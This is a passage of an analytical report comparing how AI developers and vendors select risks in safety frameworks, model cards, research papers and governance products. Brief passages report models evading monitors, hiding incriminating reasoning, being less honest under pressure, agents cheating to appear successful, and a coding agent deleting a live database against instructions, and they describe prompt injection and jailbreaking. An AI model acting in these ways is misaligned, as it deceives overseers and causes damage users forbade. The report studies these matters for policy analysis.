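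The frameworks' dates are up to 17 months apart, and some companies revise theirs often. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026 in its index *Published company policies*. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect when each company last updated its framework.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the companies that had also published frameworks by March 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these three frameworks and nine others. They found that only Google DeepMind covered all four of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research, so Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia must each have left out at least one.

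### How well the lists fit the business models

Companies that sell to businesses don't all list the same risks. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from business customers, and Cohere builds its whole strategy around them. Anthropic's voluntary policy covers biological weapons, sabotage and automated AI research, all of which Cohere sets aside. Cohere covers cyberattacks, which Anthropic leaves to its legal framework.

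How well a company identifies risks may depend more on how capable its models are than on who buys them. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI at 32% on risk identification, Anthropic at 26%, Meta at 23%, Google DeepMind and xAI at 22% each, Nvidia at 14%, Amazon at 11%, and Microsoft and Cohere at 7% each. The five highest-scoring companies all build leading chatbots, while the others are better known for selling software, chips or computing to businesses. People who train the most capable models probably know more about what those models could do, so expertise explains the gap about as well as commercial interest does.

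Automated AI research doesn't fit the omission claim well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all list it as a severe risk, though they might gain a great deal from it. Meta and xAI have no category for it, but they also compete to build advanced models, so business models don't obviously explain the difference.

Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though the company knows about the danger. In 2026 its Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic acknowledges the danger in its legal framework, which has two levels of cyber risk. There it explains that the voluntary policy uses "catastrophic" for more extreme harm, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

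Meta is a counterexample to the expectation that open-weight developers will say little about misuse. It lists cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons as risks, and its planning covers open release. It publishes measurable test thresholds for some cyberattacks but none for chemical and biological weapons.

The companies with no framework fit the expectation better. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have all released open-weight models, and none had published a safety framework by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) had promised to write one at a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. But three of the four companies are Chinese and work under different rules, so releasing open weights may not be the reason they have no framework.

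Comparing Nvidia with companies that sell models could show whether a company that sells chips lists different risks. Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia an overall score of 16%, close to the median of 18%, but that score measures how well a company describes its risk management, not which risks it prefers to discuss.

### Cohere's framework

Cohere ties the risks it lists to its customers more openly than the other companies in the table. *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* says "we prioritize mitigating risks most salient to enterprises" and rates four possible harms in the settings where businesses use Cohere's models.

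| Harm | Cohere's example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking a model for code to use in a crime | Low | High to very high |

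The two low ratings depend on who the customers are. Cohere reasons that employers usually control how staff may use company tools, and says the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. This is a sensible way to assess risk, since an accountant at work is less likely than an anonymous user to ask for malware. It also helps sales, because it implies that Cohere's approach suits businesses better than a consumer product does.

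The argument that harm is unlikely depends partly on controls that Cohere can't check. Cohere offers private installations in which it has no access to the customer's data, and it relies on those customers to monitor for misuse.

Cohere gives a different reason for setting aside biological weapons, autonomy and self-replication. It argues that studies of these dangers often don't clearly explain how the harm would happen. It says that research on biological weapons looks only at access to information and doesn't systematically compare language models with other tools such as the internet. In its announcement of the framework, Cohere (2025) said it was not focused on "speculative risks".

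That was easier to defend in February 2025 than it is now. Bengio and colleagues report that by November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added protections to new models because their own tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Cohere's models may have been less capable, but Cohere didn't give that as its reason.

Cohere's framework does include autonomy, but in a smaller form. Its list of deployment risks includes "excessive agency", a computer security term for giving an AI system more power to act than it needs, alongside prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and denial of service. Cohere thus treats autonomy as something for a customer's security team to manage, whereas Anthropic treats it as a possible cause of catastrophe.

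Cohere sells some of its remedies for the risks it lists, which makes them remedy matches. Private installation keeps a customer's data away from outsiders, and "Safety Modes" let customers limit what a model will write. Cohere also counts a model's refusal of harmless requests as a potential harm, for instance if the model refuses more often to summarise CVs that are not in English. That could be unfair to job applicants, and it would annoy paying customers.

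But Cohere is open about the risks of its own products. Discrimination in hiring is the only harm in its table that it rates high for both likelihood and severity, and it could happen when a customer uses the product as intended. Cohere notes that its customers may have a legal duty not to discriminate, so the high rating is also an exposure match.

Cohere's choice of risks also affects its test for releasing a model. The company considers a model ready if evaluations show no significant decline in safety or performance from earlier versions. Those evaluations focus on harms that Cohere can already measure or observe, so a new model could pass even if it were much more useful than earlier versions to someone making a weapon.

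Cohere's framework is the best evidence in the table that a business model can shape a risk list, because Cohere gives its customers' needs as a reason. Like its competitors, Cohere had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, and it could have copied their categories. But its doubts about the evidence may have been sincere, and one company can't establish a general pattern.

### Law and shared templates

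OpenAI's two frameworks are useful to compare because they cover the same company and products. When it published the legal framework on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the voluntary one remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. The differences between the two risk lists should therefore show what the law added.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must look for risks beyond a fixed list of four that they must always consider: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI and Anthropic each list exactly these four in their legal frameworks. Neither company's voluntary framework has a category for manipulation, and Anthropic's has no threshold for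 cyberattacks.

The law seems to have done more to get manipulation listed as a risk than to produce a plan for dealing with it. OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and sets no severity levels for it, though it does for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring a model after release works better than testing it beforehand, which may be true of influence campaigns. OpenAI also includes nuclear weapons in its legal framework, but says nobody can fully study that risk without classified information. Its voluntary framework lists nuclear weapons only as a subject for further research.

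California's SB 53 sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and both companies' legal frameworks use it with small changes. OpenAI's voluntary threshold is far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's legal framework also defines loss of control to include acts that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. SB 53 names the same crimes, and an engineer would be unlikely to choose them independently.

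Law explains the older entries less well, because lawmakers drew on existing company frameworks. Companies also borrow from one another. In its voluntary framework, OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for its criteria and notes that some of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. Smaller developers can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR based mainly on the EU code and released for anyone to reuse. Two companies that adapted it would produce similar lists even if one sold chatbots and the other sold tools for factories.

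Industry guidance can have the same effect within a single category. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that companies planning for cyberattacks typically start from the worst outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, and can identify these from past disasters such as the NotPetya attack of 2017. A company that follows this advice will probably write more about spectacular attacks and less about the everyday fraud that its customers are more likely to encounter.

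Law therefore explains the inclusion of manipulation and the threshold of 50 deaths better than business models do. Imitation probably explains much of the similarity in the older categories. Neither law nor imitation explains why Cohere set aside biological weapons when its competitors had already listed them.

### How companies justify what they leave out

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere. OpenAI scored highest for coverage of known risks, at 63%, partly because it divides loss of control into several specific dangers. Google DeepMind was second, at 43%. Nine of the 12 companies monitored two to four kinds of risk.

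Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for explaining why they left risks out. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company judged a risk to be small, overlooked it or avoided it. Cohere scored 10% or less, although Stelling and colleagues quote its reasons at length and those reasons are specific enough for a biologist to dispute. A low score can therefore mean that the scorers found a company's reasons unconvincing.

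No company scored above 10% for a process to discover new kinds of risk. A company that doesn't search for new risks will tend to keep the categories it began with, which helps shared templates last.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised, not whether the promises were good or whether the companies kept them. The Anthropic policy they scored dates from May 2025, before a major revision. They disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. A high score shows that a framework resembles their model of good risk management, which may be a good one, but it doesn't measure honesty.

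The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies on their frameworks. Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Stelling and colleagues had put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind, so small differences in rank mean little. The Institute's reviewers noted gaps in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on automated AI research, and criticised Meta's treatment of chemical and biological weapons.

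One of the Institute's reviewers called companies' definition of danger "overly narrow", with "no discussion of how risks are chosen", and thought the prevailing focus was out of touch with real risks, including death. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they allege chatbots encouraged, yet none of the six companies in the table has a category for emotional dependence or self-harm. Companies that list manipulation mostly mean things like election interference, which lets them blame malicious users, and the category doesn't cover a chatbot that keeps a lonely person talking.

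The criteria for listing a risk help explain why some risks are left out. OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irreversible. Meta's criteria are similar but don't require the danger to be measurable. Gradual harms such as emotional dependence and job losses would have trouble meeting these criteria, as would harms that social media already causes. Concentrated power might count as irreversible, but neither company lists it.

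These criteria make sense for safety, because a developer can't rely on trial and error when the first error could kill thousands of people. They also tend to exclude the slower harms that come from selling a chatbot people use for hours or software that replaces staff. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many less severe harms. Leaving emotional dependence out of its framework would therefore be self-protective only if OpenAI also avoided the subject in its public documents about ChatGPT.

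## Model cards and published safety research

OpenAI's safety framework has no category for emotional dependence, but the company tests for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance as one of six subjects in its tests for users under 18. OpenAI adds that its model should not encourage users of any age to form exclusive or dependent relationships. The company therefore addresses this risk publicly, even though it may gain when people use ChatGPT for longer. But the tests use deliberately difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that the scores don't show how often such problems occur in normal use, so readers still can't tell how many people become dependent on ChatGPT.

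A company can add a warning to a document at almost no cost, but it has to pay people to run tests and do research. Model cards and research papers are therefore better evidence than warnings of which risks a company takes seriously, if the company did the work and wrote the text itself.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Many developers don't write their own description of their models' risks. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. They searched the cards for sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse, and found them in 64,116 cards, or 14%. In 52,983 of those, the developer had not filled in the website's template. Only 9,668 cards described any risks.

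After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 model cards with unique text. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short phrase and sort the risks into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. GPT-4o sorted each risk three times, and the team kept the domains it assigned at least twice. Its output matched the human coders' results on 90% of 50 sampled cards for extraction and 84% of 50 sampled risks for sorting. The team then merged similar entries by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks.

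The study compared the model cards with 967 risks from researchers' lists in the MIT repository and with 869 harmful events in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports.

| Domain | Share of risks in model cards | Share of risks in researchers' lists | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
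| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The two remaining domains make up most of the risks in the model cards. Discrimination and toxic content account for 44% of the risks and 27% of incidents, and technical failures and limitations for 37% and 24%.

Deliberate misuse is the largest gap in developers' coverage of risks. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of recorded incidents, but developers rarely mention them, and when they do, the warning can be too vague to help. For example, one video generator's card includes a warning that the model "outputs realistic faces", but readers have to infer that a criminal could use it to impersonate someone.

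The incident figures are a poor guide to slower harms. A newspaper can report a deepfake scam the day after it happens, but may never report that office staff have gradually stopped checking a chatbot's answers. Rao and colleagues make a similar point in defence of the researchers, who write much more about social and economic harm than journalists do.

Large companies, too, rarely mention overreliance and job losses in their documents, and commercial interest is one possible reason. That explanation is weaker for Hugging Face, where many of the people uploading models have little or nothing to sell. They seem to write about what they notice while building a model, such as its trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which supports the expertise explanation. However, Rao and colleagues don't separate companies from individuals, so companies may still omit these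 risks for different reasons than hobbyists do.

Between October 2022 and July 2024, malicious use rose fourfold as a share of the distinct risks listed, and privacy and security rose sixfold, both from very low levels. Rao and colleagues think this is probably because more models could handle images and sound as well as text.

### Why copied text weakens the counts

Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact copies of others. Most of those were unfilled templates, which show neglect but don't distort a count of risks. Copying matters more among the 9,668 cards that described risks, fewer than a third of which had their own text. Rao and colleagues suggest that people who adapt an existing model often keep the original developer's risk section.

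Counting the model cards that warn about bias can overstate how many developers worry about it. If a thousand people adapt one company's model and keep its warning, the count rises by a thousand, though only one company chose to write about bias. If that company had chosen its words to suit its business, the count would also make its priorities look like those of the whole field.

Rao and colleagues removed copies from their catalogue but kept them when comparing developers with researchers and incidents. That comparison uses 37,401 mentions, or about 13 for each distinct risk. They argue that the other two sources also contain repeats, since several papers can name the same risk. But two research teams that list the same risk have probably each decided to include it, whereas a developer may copy a card without considering the risks it lists. In the study, the two largest domains have the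 same shares with and without copies, so copying may not have changed the ranking much.

### What the largest developers test

Large developers write their own system cards, so the space they give each risk is more informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It has a detailed table of contents, and the page counts below run from the start of one section to the start of the next.

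| Subject | Pages | Is it one of the four risks in the EU's code of practice? |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, including deception and evading safeguards | 52 | Yes, as loss of control |
| General abilities | 40 | No |
| Welfare of the model | 27 | No |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 14 | Yes |
| Automated AI research | 9 | No, but Anthropic's own policy covers it |
| Prompt injection | 9 | Not by name |
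| Political and social bias, and elections | 7 | No |
| Users' suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 4 | No |
| Influence campaigns | 2 | Yes, as manipulation |
| Child safety | 2 | No |

About 43% of the main text covers subjects that the EU code names. California also has rules on catastrophic risk, so the law probably requires some version of the sections on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic wrote 52 pages on alignment.

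Customer demand probably doesn't explain the 27 pages on whether the model itself might suffer, nearly seven times the space given to users' mental health, because few customers can be asking for this. Imitation is also unlikely, since few other risk lists cover the subject. The beliefs of Anthropic's founders and staff seem a better explanation, although a sceptic could reply that worrying about a model's feelings makes the model sound impressive. The nine pages on prompt injection fit the business model better, because companies that let Claude read their email and browse the web need to know how well it resists such attacks.

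No section heading mentions job losses, energy use, copyright or the concentration of power. These omissions are only weak evidence of self-protection, because a system card reports tests of one model, and nobody can test a single model for its effect on employment.

Page counts are a rough measure, since a chart can fill half a page, and they vary between cards from the same company. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card for Anthropic's previous model in this series ran to 319 pages, about one and a half times as long as this one. The order of subjects is more stable. In the card for the model that Anthropic released in November, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the main risk sections keep their earlier section numbers. The company may therefore leave a subject in its place partly out of habit.

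OpenAI's card is a web page without page numbers, but it opens with the seven points the company considers most important. Cyberattacks come first, because GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for them. The other points cover resistance to users who try to bypass the model's safeguards, alignment, two aspects of monitoring, safe behaviour in browsers and workplaces, and high-risk conversations, including those with teenagers.

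Both companies put severe misuse and alignment near the front. The clearest difference is OpenAI's section on teenagers, which covers romantic roleplay, eating disorders and reminders to take a break. This matches OpenAI's exposure from its large consumer business and the lawsuits over suicides, but a company with many teenage users also has a good reason to test how its model treats them.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compares documents for older models more briefly, but it covers Google and an open-weight developer, Meta. It found detailed sections on training data, sustainability and safety tests in Google's document for Gemini 3. Meta's document for Llama 4 emphasised the model's environmental footprint, safeguards, critical risks and behaviour after fine-tuning (further training that changes a model). The review's summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 include many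 tests for dangerous abilities and deception but nothing on the environment.

Meta's business model gives it an innocent reason to pay attention to fine-tuning, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. The environmental sections count against the claim that companies omit risks tied to their own business, because the companies that wrote them, Google and Meta, run enormous data centres. Saeri and colleagues found that companies that supply computing also tend to write about environmental effects.

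The 2026 cards also include results that make the products look worse. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. The companies would probably have left these results out if the cards were only advertisements.

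The cybersecurity results are more ambiguous. The abilities that make Mythos 5.1 dangerous also power Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic offers business customers for finding flaws in their code, so reporting a high score in that part of the card both discloses a risk and advertises the product.

### Safety research at three companies

Companies have more freedom over research than over system cards, because no law requires them to write particular papers. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included only technical work on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They sorted the papers into nine approaches and added two for which they found no papers. They also considered how each approach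 might help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

| Approach | Papers | Main incentives, according to Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend |
| Interpretability, or working out how a model reasons from its internal workings | 19 | Attracts skilled staff and may help improve models, but few customers notice |
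| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up high-stakes markets and avoids embarrassing failures |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Satisfies regulators and lets companies shape the tests |
| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Weak, since it may make models less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | Makes products more reliable |
| Safety by design, using alternatives to current methods | 2 | Weak, since it doesn't improve current products |
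| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and prevents damaging leaks |
| Building small misaligned models to study | 1 | Negative, since it may cause alarm, regulation or legal liability |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Mixed, since it helps sell agents but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | Weak, apart from allowing companies to use models they don't fully trust |

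The largest group of papers, on training with human feedback, fits the commercial explanation best. This training began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more pleasant to use. The interpretability papers fit less well. Anthropic wrote most of them, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain them better than incentives that all companies share.

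Delaney and colleagues both counted the papers and judged the incentives, so hindsight may have made the two match more closely. People can easily think of a commercial reason for almost any research once it exists. Concern about large-scale AI risks also helped motivate the founding of all three companies, but the team chose not to consider the values of staff and leaders, so the study can't separate the effects of founders' beliefs from those of commercial interest.

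Their predictions are a fairer test. One was that companies would do more research on control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned, if outsiders showed the approach was promising. By September 2026, Anthropic was testing whether its model could complete hidden tasks without detection. OpenAI was monitoring Astra for misalignment whenever it used tools for customers, which the company says takes significant computing power. This fits the companies' commercial incentives, since agents are hard to sell if nobody trusts them. But the models had also become better at evading oversight, so greater danger would also explain the change.

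Nobody appears to have repeated the count with papers from 2026. A newer study, *Whose Safety?* (2026), covers the wider field without separating companies from universities. It found that research on understanding models, including interpretability, fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to about 33% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending or restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. The study links this shift to the spread of chatbots, which researchers everywhere could attack and defend.

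### Companies compared with universities

If commercial interest keeps companies from studying the harms of their own products, we would expect universities to study those harms much more than companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) offers the best available comparison. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the study divided credit according to each institution's share of the authors.

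The team then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms. Papers with these words made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The last two columns below give rates because the universities published more than twice as many papers as the companies.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
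|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A gap of less than two percentage points weakens the commercial explanation. Strauss and colleagues call the companies' neglect of these subjects severe, but the universities, which don't depend on selling chatbots, devoted 94% of their papers to other subjects. Something besides sales must account for most of the shortfall.

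The subjects companies chose fit the commercial explanation better than the total does. Companies wrote about false statements and coding errors, which drive customers away, at twice the universities' rate. They wrote about misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer, at about a third of the universities' rate. Without the papers on errors, the shares are roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities.

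Research on flattery and persuasion doesn't fit this pattern. A company might prefer not to study flattery because it may keep people talking to a chatbot, yet companies and universities published on both topics at nearly the same rate. Neither group had any papers on addiction or on the relationships people form with chatbots, and commercial interest could explain that gap only for the companies.

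The search may have missed some papers on these subjects because its keywords for behaviour included "addictive" and "sycophancy" but not "loneliness" or "emotional dependence". This omission affects both groups, so it casts more doubt on the finding of zero papers than on the comparison between the groups.

Universities are also an imperfect baseline. Their researchers can't see most conversations with commercial chatbots, while companies can see their own and may choose not to publish what they find. The two groups could therefore neglect the same harms for different reasons. Researchers also often move between companies and universities. Strauss and colleagues argue that concern about human extinction, which they call an ideology, spread from the companies to university research centres and drew attention away from everyday harms. If they are right, beliefs explain part of the gap in research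 on those harms at both companies and universities.

Anthropic's system card from September 2026 has seven pages on bias and elections. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, so their conclusion that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias goes too far. Companies may have moved some of this work from papers to product documents, where it gets less outside review. Safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

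### Research that companies don't publish

Both studies count only what companies chose to release. Delaney and colleagues say safety research may go unpublished because it could help competitors build better models, help foreign governments, or show attackers how to get around a defence. They add that some researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the security problem as a trade-off between openness, which allows accountability, and secrecy, which keeps knowledge from people who would misuse it.

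These reasons distort the counts in different directions. If companies withhold the research that most improves their products, their published work will look less commercial than their research as a whole. If they withhold work on defences, they will seem to care less about misuse than they do. Delaney and colleagues suspect that the count of ten papers understates the attention companies give to robustness in particular.

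Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering model outputs, although companies routinely do both. They also found signs that companies published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, possibly because the company wanted to keep results from competitors. A company that publishes fewer papers on a risk could therefore have lost interest in it, or the research could have become too valuable to share.

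Companies may also never start some safety research. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that safety research inside a company will always struggle to compete with projects that more obviously make money. Outsiders can't tell research that a company never began from research it kept secret.

Access to companies' records would help outsiders study the harms, whatever the companies choose to publish. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved researchers limited, privacy-protected access to records of how people use their models, with legal protection for companies that take part. Researchers could then measure, for instance, whether a chatbot designed to keep people engaged makes them dependent on it. The proposal comes from the AI Disclosures Project, so the group's remedy also matches its own work. But the companies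 hold the data and have good commercial reasons not to publish evidence that a customer's lawyer could use against them.

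## Companies that sell a remedy for the risks they list

A company that sells protection against AI risks gains when customers know about them, whereas a chatbot developer may have commercial reasons to keep evidence of harm to itself. IBM and Cisco both publish long lists of AI risks and sell software to manage them, so they are good cases for checking whether the risks a company lists match the remedies it sells. Adobe and the leading AI developers publish shorter lists, but they also sell products that address risks they stress.

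### IBM's Risk Atlas and its governance software

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is a public catalogue that describes each risk, explains why it matters and, where possible, gives a real example. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks by whether they arise in a model's training data, during its use, in its output or outside the technology. IBM has since added a category for AI agents. The company also sells watsonx.governance, software that companies use to approve, document and monitor their AI systems.

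| Part of the Atlas | Examples | Matching features in watsonx.governance |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a model in use | Prompt injection, jailbreaking | Automated scores |
| Harmful or false output | Toxic output, hallucination | Automated scores; alerts for hate speech and abuse |
| Bias | Output bias | Automated scores; continuous checks |
| Privacy | Exposure of personal information | Monitoring for leaks |
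| Governance | Lack of model transparency | Factsheets that document a model |
| Effects on society | Job losses, environmental harm | Risk library and questionnaires |

The Atlas listed more than 60 risks in 2025, and how many of them lack an IBM remedy depends on what counts as one. The software's testing tool scores models on eight of these risks, according to IBM's *Model risk evaluation engine*, a page of the product manual, so more than 50 have no remedy if only automated scores count. But the product also includes the Atlas itself and questionnaires that help customers decide which risks apply to them, according to Cassagnol and Hind in *IBM enhances the capabilities of watsonx.governance*, so every risk has a remedy if a questionnaire counts.

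The looser rule makes the match meaningless, because the software would cover any risk IBM added to the Atlas. Shuffling products between firms would reveal nothing. The stricter rule gives the more believable result that IBM has built tests for risks that software can measure, but also lists many others.

The eight effects on society in IBM's list are the best evidence that the list extends beyond risks the company can fix. They include job losses, environmental harm, human exploitation and damage to people's ability to make their own choices. IBM sells AI for automating office work, so its inclusion of job losses counts against the idea that it omits risks to protect itself. But the entry is mildly worded. Bagehorn and colleagues write that people might lose their jobs "if they are not reskilled", which makes retraining sound like the answer. None of the eight covers the concentration of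 power.

IBM released its watsonx.governance software slightly before its list of risks, the Atlas. Futurum Group's analyst note *IBM watsonx.governance Tackles AI Risk Management* (2023) put the software's release later that year. IBM's ethics board published the white paper behind the Atlas, *Foundation models* (2024), in February 2024, and several Atlas entries are dated 6 March in IBM's open-source code. This order fits the idea that IBM wrote the list to support a product.

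However, IBM's researchers had built free tools for measuring fairness, privacy and resistance to attack before generative AI became common, so their expertise is older than both the Atlas and the testing tool. The Atlas also seems to have influenced the testing tool, which came later. Bagehorn and colleagues say one aim of the Atlas was to find newly identified risks that IBM could measure or reduce.

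IBM is open about the commercial use of its list, the Atlas. In *Expanding on ethical considerations of foundation models*, it says the Atlas lets people explore risks and "IBM solutions to help mitigate these risks". Bagehorn and colleagues describe the Atlas as a way to start conversations with businesses that are considering AI. Some entries are written for those businesses, such as the one on jailbreaking, which lists fines and damage to reputation as possible consequences for companies.

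IBM's executives also combine warnings with product announcements. According to CIO Dive, Ritika Gunnar, IBM's general manager of data and AI, warned of "steep consequences" when companies don't properly govern or secure AI agents. Her warning was part of an announcement of tools for doing both.

### Cisco's framework and AI Defense

Cisco's list fits its product more closely than IBM's does. The table below compares the framework with the features Cisco described in its September 2026 overview of AI Defense.

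| Part of Cisco's framework | AI Defense feature |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection and other manipulation of a model | Simulated attacks; filters on inputs and outputs |
| 22 threats from the components used to build AI systems | Scans of model files, tools and other components |
| 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools | Scans of tool servers; filters between agents and tools |
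| 25 categories of harmful content | Simulated attacks; filters for toxicity, hate speech and other common problems |
| Agents that fail without an attacker, added in 2026 | No ready-made filter in the overview; customers can build their own |

Almost every category has a possible remedy, because customers can design their own tests and filters. Counting only the filters that the overview names would leave most of the 25 content categories without one. For example, Cisco offers no ready-made filter for unauthorised medical advice or animal abuse, though its product might still test for them.

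The framework lists environmental harm among the harmful things that people might ask a model for or that a model might produce. The category doesn't cover the electricity and water used by data centres, which Cisco supplies with networking equipment. A coder who read the heading but not the definition could wrongly credit Cisco with acknowledging environmental harm from its own business.

Cisco had completed its purchase of the AI security company Robust Intelligence by 24 September 2024 (Cisco, 2024). It announced its AI Defense product on 15 January 2025, eleven months before the framework (Cisco, 2025). Cisco describes Robust Intelligence's work as foundational to AI Defense.

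Cisco had a list before this framework, though. An earlier version of its product page linked to a taxonomy of AI threats, and in slides from 2025 Cisco advertised tests in more than 200 safety and security categories. So the framework may partly be a tidier description of what the product already tested for.

Cisco's marketing makes the commercial explanation more plausible. In *The New Baseline for AI Security*, the company calls the framework "vendor-agnostic", meaning it doesn't depend on any one seller's products, but also says it has built the framework into its AI Defense product. Cisco's website presents the taxonomy under that product's name. Chang and colleagues say the framework covers "the full range of AI risks", although it leaves out job losses and concentrated power.

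Chang and colleagues also compare Cisco's framework with others on seven points, such as content safety, supply chains and multi-agent systems. Only Cisco's gets a "yes" on all seven. The comparison may be accurate, but Cisco chose the points, and its AI Defense product has features for content, supply chains and agents. The comparison omits effects on workers, on which IBM's Atlas would have scored better.

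About nine months later, Cisco revised the framework, as it explains in *Evolving With Agentic Risk*. It merged prompt injection with jailbreaking because researchers disagreed about how to tell them apart, and because separating them made automatic detection less reliable. This is unusually direct evidence that the requirements of detection software shaped a list of risks. But the merger changed how Cisco classified the attacks, not how dangerous it said they were.

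The revision also added a category for agents that exceed their authority, drift from their goal, or cheat to appear successful. Cisco warns that a filter for harmful content would probably miss these failures. It gives recent examples, including an AI coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after being told not to change anything. Cisco could have added the category because of these incidents, without any sales motive. It has also written detailed rules for recognising the failures, so it may now be using the list to plan its next product.

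### Adobe's two causes

Adobe sells software for making and editing images, and it stresses two risks of AI image generation: that people can't tell where an image came from, and that developers train models on artists' work without permission. Its remedy for the first is Content Credentials, which are labels attached to a file that can show who made it and whether they used AI. For the second, Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, on licensed images from its stock library, openly licensed work, and work no longer under copyright.

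Adobe began promoting provenance labels in 2019, more than three years before it launched its image generator, Firefly, in March 2023. Its concern about where images come from can't have begun as advertising for the generator, though the labels also make its editing software more useful. Its emphasis on licensed training data is harder to separate from sales, because Adobe used it to distinguish Firefly from competitors at Firefly's launch. Adobe later offered business customers protection against copyright claims.

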